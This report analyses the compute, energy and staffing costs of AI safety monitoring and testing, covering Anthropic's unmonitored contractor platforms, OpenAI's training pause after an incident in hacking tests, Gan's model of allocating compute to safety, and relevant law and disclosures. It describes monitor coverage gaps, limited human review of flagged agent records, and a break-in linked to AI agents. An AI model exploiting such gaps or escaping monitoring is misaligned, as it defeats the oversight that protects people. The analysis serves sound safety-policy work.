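The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes platforms on which contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. The company's February 2026 risk report had also overlooked these platforms as a source of risk, and it has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed that month from "very low" to "low". Separately, a few contractors on these platforms exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable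 models.

Filtering those chats would have been cheap. If each one contained ten short answers and Anthropic had used its older monitors, which add about 0.08 Wh per answer, the filters would have used 107 megawatt-hours. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's model, the electricity would have cost about $9,000, and the computing as a whole about $130,000. According to the registration figures in Gan's paper, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or about $130,000 every three minutes. The gap was still open in February, a month after Anthropic's researchers had described monitors with an overhead of around 1%.

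It is much harder to establish whether developers repeat safety tests after quantizing a model, and Kadadekar did not survey developers. OpenAI's accounts of the incident and of its new safeguards cover monitoring, isolation and training, but don't mention quantized versions. OpenAI may well test those versions without announcing it. If developers skip these tests, it probably isn't to save energy, because the tests use so little.

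Staff time can be scarcer than computing power. Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for a closer look, and people review roughly the 50 with the highest priority, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). If each review took 20 minutes, 50 records would take about 17 hours and all 100,000 would take about 33,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 800 people. Fifty is not necessarily too few, since most flagged records may be harmless. But making the monitoring systems more energy-efficient would not speed up human review.

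### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI's response to the incident is the best evidence that a developer will accept large costs for safety. On July 20, 2026, it shut down the service that ran code for models in training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, early evidence suggested that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems on its own. OpenAI then confined Astra to more secure environments. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

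Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, though the break-in had shown how urgent they were. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had also committed to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. The pause therefore doesn't show what the company would have done after an incident without that commitment or a model as capable as Astra.

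The restrictions on Astra hardly reduced total computation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that GPU time for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after August 7, while GPU time for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. If Astra-class models had been using 100 units of GPU time, they lost 59.2 units and other models gained about 50. For that gain to be a 17.2% increase, the other models must have been using about 293 units before, so the total fell from about 393 units to 384, or about 2%.

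Energy use probably changed just as little that week, because researchers found other uses for the chips. OpenAI did give up time on its strongest model. The earlier restrictions had reduced computing more, because reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment. Even then, most of the Astra computation before August 6 was used to test the safety and security improvements.

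OpenAI also moved employees to security, safety and alignment, and gave safety work priority when moving projects into the new environments. It will pay for the roughly 20% monitoring overhead itself instead of billing customers, though the amount isn't public. That is a real commitment for a company that, as The Next Web notes, doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

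Days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic argued in a risk report that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. It had earlier agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios also mentions reports that some investors wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, though another investor found them credible. Investors' wishes may not have influenced the February change. Amodei later called for companies to slow down together.

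Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but expected market pressure to partly determine how long it lasts. This seems right, since a company can recover from a two-week delay, especially if its rivals face similar problems. OpenAI will find it harder to keep its commitment to the 20% overhead if a rival with less monitoring releases better models for a year and nothing goes wrong.

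### What testing costs beside training

Testing a model before release usually takes much less computation than training it, even when the tests involve agents. ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the July incident, has 898 tasks. Running them all ten times would use about 1.3 megawatt-hours, assuming 150 watt-hours per task, the reference value for a task delegated to a coding agent. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 4,000 megawatt-hours at peak speed, or about 3,000 times as much.

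This estimate may be far too low for the hardest tests. The agents behind the July incident reasoned at great length, and some ran for days. If every attempt used 100 times as much energy, ten rounds of ExploitGym would take about 135 megawatt-hours, or 3.4% of the training run. Monitoring the agents at a 20% overhead would add 27 megawatt-hours and cost about $32,000 in computing, including about $2,300 for electricity. In August, a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were each using more than $7,000 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, so the monitoring would have cost less than five days of one such researcher's use.

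Developers run many tests on many versions of a model, so the total cost is higher. They also need people to build secure environments, examine unexpected results and decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Delay may be the largest expense. If a test left 1% of Anthropic's computing power idle for a day, the company would waste about $600,000, almost 20 times the estimated cost of monitoring ExploitGym.

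Cost pressure is therefore more likely to affect how long a developer tests than how much electricity it uses for testing. Speeding up a test, for example by running it on more chips at once, could help even if it used more energy. But some tests can't be shortened this way. A developer that wants to know how an agent behaves over two weeks of work has to let it work for about two weeks, or find a convincing substitute.

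### Gan's model of who should pay for safety

Extra computing power for safety has to come from some other use. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines that choice in a mathematical model from October 2026, revised in November. A developer divides its computing power among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), with

$$x + s + i = 1$$

In the model, a regulator sets the shares to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The shares must not reduce customers' service by more than a certain amount or delay any new capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer.

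The model covers the 18 months from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the best human experts. The developer starts by giving 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the computing power it gets, so halving its share reduces its speed to about 71%. This delays the developer by only 4.1 months because the total keeps growing.

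The danger per month is

$$\lambda = \left(h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right)e^{-S}$$

where F is how capable the AI has become and S is the safety knowledge accumulated so far. The first term, h, is the danger of having a model of that capability in use for another month. The second, k, is the danger of each step towards a stronger model. Slower research adds months of exposure at each level, but it also gives safety researchers more time to learn before the next one. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

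$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

Safety research has diminishing returns. In the baseline, half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Increasing that share from 5% to 14.8% therefore speeds up safety learning by only 36%.

Gan's main result is that the better source of the extra computing power depends on whether customers can use capability research's chips once the research is finished. Taking computing power from customers reduces their service immediately but delays nothing, whereas taking it from capability research delays both better models and the release of those chips. If customers could use the chips at once, the later release loses them a lot of service, and in the baseline it is better to take computing power from customers. Each unit of service they lose then reduces H by 0.084, compared with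 0.062 if the computing power comes from capability research. But chips built for training may suit customers' requests badly. If customers can't use any of them, the figure for capability research rises to 0.111, which makes research the better source.

The break-even point is 63.5%, meaning the share of computing power that customers could use once research has finished. The shares and probabilities below come from Gan's baseline, with the same limit on lost service in the last two rows:

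| Allocation | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 50.0% | 5.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Customers pay | 50.0% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Research pays, if customers can't use the freed chips | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45.0% | 54.8% |

Timing matters more than the source in this example. Safety knowledge gained early reduces all later danger, and early computing power is worth less to customers because the models are weaker. A schedule that starts with more than a third of computing power on safety, then gradually reduces that share, lowers the probability to 51.0%. All the computing power for safety is taken from customers, who lose no more service than in the second row.

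These probabilities depend on two judgments that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. One is the starting probability of 75%. The other is that a 12-month pause at the start would lower it to 40%, which Gan uses to set the productivity of safety research. The model calculates what follows from these inputs but doesn't test whether they are right. If the starting probability is 25%, with a matching change to the effect of a pause, the best schedule paid for by customers lowers it to about 14%. The break-even point stays at 63.5%, so it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is overall.

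The break-even point does depend on other assumptions. The baseline assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of the computing power customers get. If the value levels off faster, the break-even point can rise to 240%, which means that capability research should pay no matter what customers can use. If it levels off more slowly, the break-even point can fall to 43%. Capability research should also pay in every case if it takes more than 64% of computing power. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was for something other than serving paying customers, which suggests that research should pay there. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be lower than 64%.

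The model recommends an allocation but can't predict what a company will choose, because the developer in it has no goals of its own and follows the regulator's instructions. Gan infers from the registration statement that Anthropic values a chip used for research more than the revenue the chip could earn from customers. If so, the company would be especially reluctant to take computing power from research, the source that Gan's rule favours.

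When OpenAI restricted one model in August, most of the freed chips went to research on other models. A regulator that wanted the chips used for safety would have to require that and check that the company complied. Checking would be hard because some safety research also makes models more capable. In Gan's tests of fixed rules, not knowing whether safety work has this side effect leads to worse choices than not knowing how productive the work is.

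### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes duties on robustness and on energy, but they mostly apply to different things. The robustness duty covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems need an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their developers have to address adversarial examples where relevant. Developers also have to record the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system. Under the original Act, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. If the postponement became law before the original date, developers don't yet have to meet the robustness duty.

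The energy duty covers general-purpose models, which include large language models, and has applied since August 2, 2025. Developers must document a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the information to regulators on request. They don't have to publish it or separately list the energy used for testing and monitoring. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

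The Act also requires adversarial testing for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure this report uses for a leading model. The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including with fines, from August 2, 2026.

A developer can meet all these duties at once, because the energy duty requires a record of energy use but doesn't limit it. A company that doubled its safety testing might have to document higher energy use, but it wouldn't break any rule. The Act doesn't say which aim should come first if saving energy makes a model less robust. In practice, the robustness duty is stricter because it requires high-risk systems to reach a certain standard.

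The Act also has no general exemption for safety computation. Its preamble describes the computation that counts towards the 10^25 threshold as work intended to make a model more capable before release. On that wording, running a monitor or a safety test would not push a model over the threshold. But this affects only how regulators classify the model, and the energy used for safety work still counts towards the model's energy consumption.

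In the United States, the main state laws cover safety but not energy. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois also requires safety frameworks. A 2026 US bill would require energy reporting, but separately from these safety duties.

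Under a framework law, a developer that breaks its own promises, such as a commitment to pause when a model reaches a certain level, can face legal problems as well as embarrassment. But the developer can still write weaker promises. California allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so a company under cost pressure could lower its standard openly. The public would have a chance to object, but the law doesn't set a minimum amount of testing or monitoring.

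The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint commitment by six AI and chip companies in September 2026, also doesn't specify how much computing power should go to safety or which other uses should get less, as Gan points out. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Internal teams are to make sure the controls work, independent auditors are to assess them, and a board committee is to oversee the results.

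Aviation comes closer to combining energy efficiency with certification because, under European guidance, developers test the final model within the limits of the onboard device. The power limit comes from the aircraft, though, not from a policy of saving energy.

The lack of an exemption for safety computation would matter more if a government capped or taxed AI companies' energy use. Monitors would then count against the cap, and a company could comply by monitoring less. A broad exemption would remove that incentive but give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work. An exemption only for monitors and required tests would be easier to check, because an auditor can see whether a monitor ran on a given task. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum share for safety research would have the same labelling problem as a broad exemption.

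### Disclosures that would settle the question

Companies have started to publish relevant figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in one week of that month.

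That 6% can't show whether cost limits safety. It covers one week, and Gan describes the labels behind it as best-effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so a small share could still represent a lot of work. A company could also devote 20% to safety research and still leave a whole group of users unmonitored.

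Five kinds of disclosure would be more useful:

1. **Coverage.** The developer would publish the share of its models' work that each monitor covers, including training, tests and contractors' use, and give a reason for every exclusion.
2. **Overhead.** For each monitor, it would report the extra computing power and energy, the total amount of computation monitored, and the share of planted incidents the monitor catches.
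3. **Versions.** It would list every quantized or otherwise compressed version in service, with the date and results of its latest safety test.
4. **Rejected safeguards.** It would record each safeguard that staff proposed and managers rejected, delayed or weakened, along with the estimated cost and whether the shortage was of energy, money, chips, staff or time.
5. **Freed resources.** When a monitor became cheaper or a training run stopped, it would show where the chips went next, as OpenAI did for Astra.

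The second and fifth kinds could provide a fairly direct test. If a developer reduces a monitor's overhead from 20% to 2% and soon starts monitoring work it had left out, overhead was probably the obstacle. If coverage stays the same and the freed chips go to capability research, lower overhead is not enough, and wider monitoring would depend more on rules or outside pressure. Comparing several companies would help separate the effect of lower overhead from that of a recent incident.

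Someone outside the company has to check the figures, and confidentiality makes this difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it.

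Figures on coverage and overhead would reveal much less to a competitor than details of how a company trains its models. A developer could publish that it monitors 97% of its agents' work at an overhead of 12% without explaining how the monitor works. The list of rejected safeguards is more sensitive, because attackers could use it to find weaknesses. An evaluator could read the full list and publish only how often each kind of shortage led to a rejection.

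Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams' access. The evaluators could compare the list of model versions on its servers with the dates of its safety tests, and check a random sample of agent tasks to see whether a monitor was running. These checks would take very little computing power and would also uncover gaps the company doesn't know about, such as the one on its contractors' platforms.
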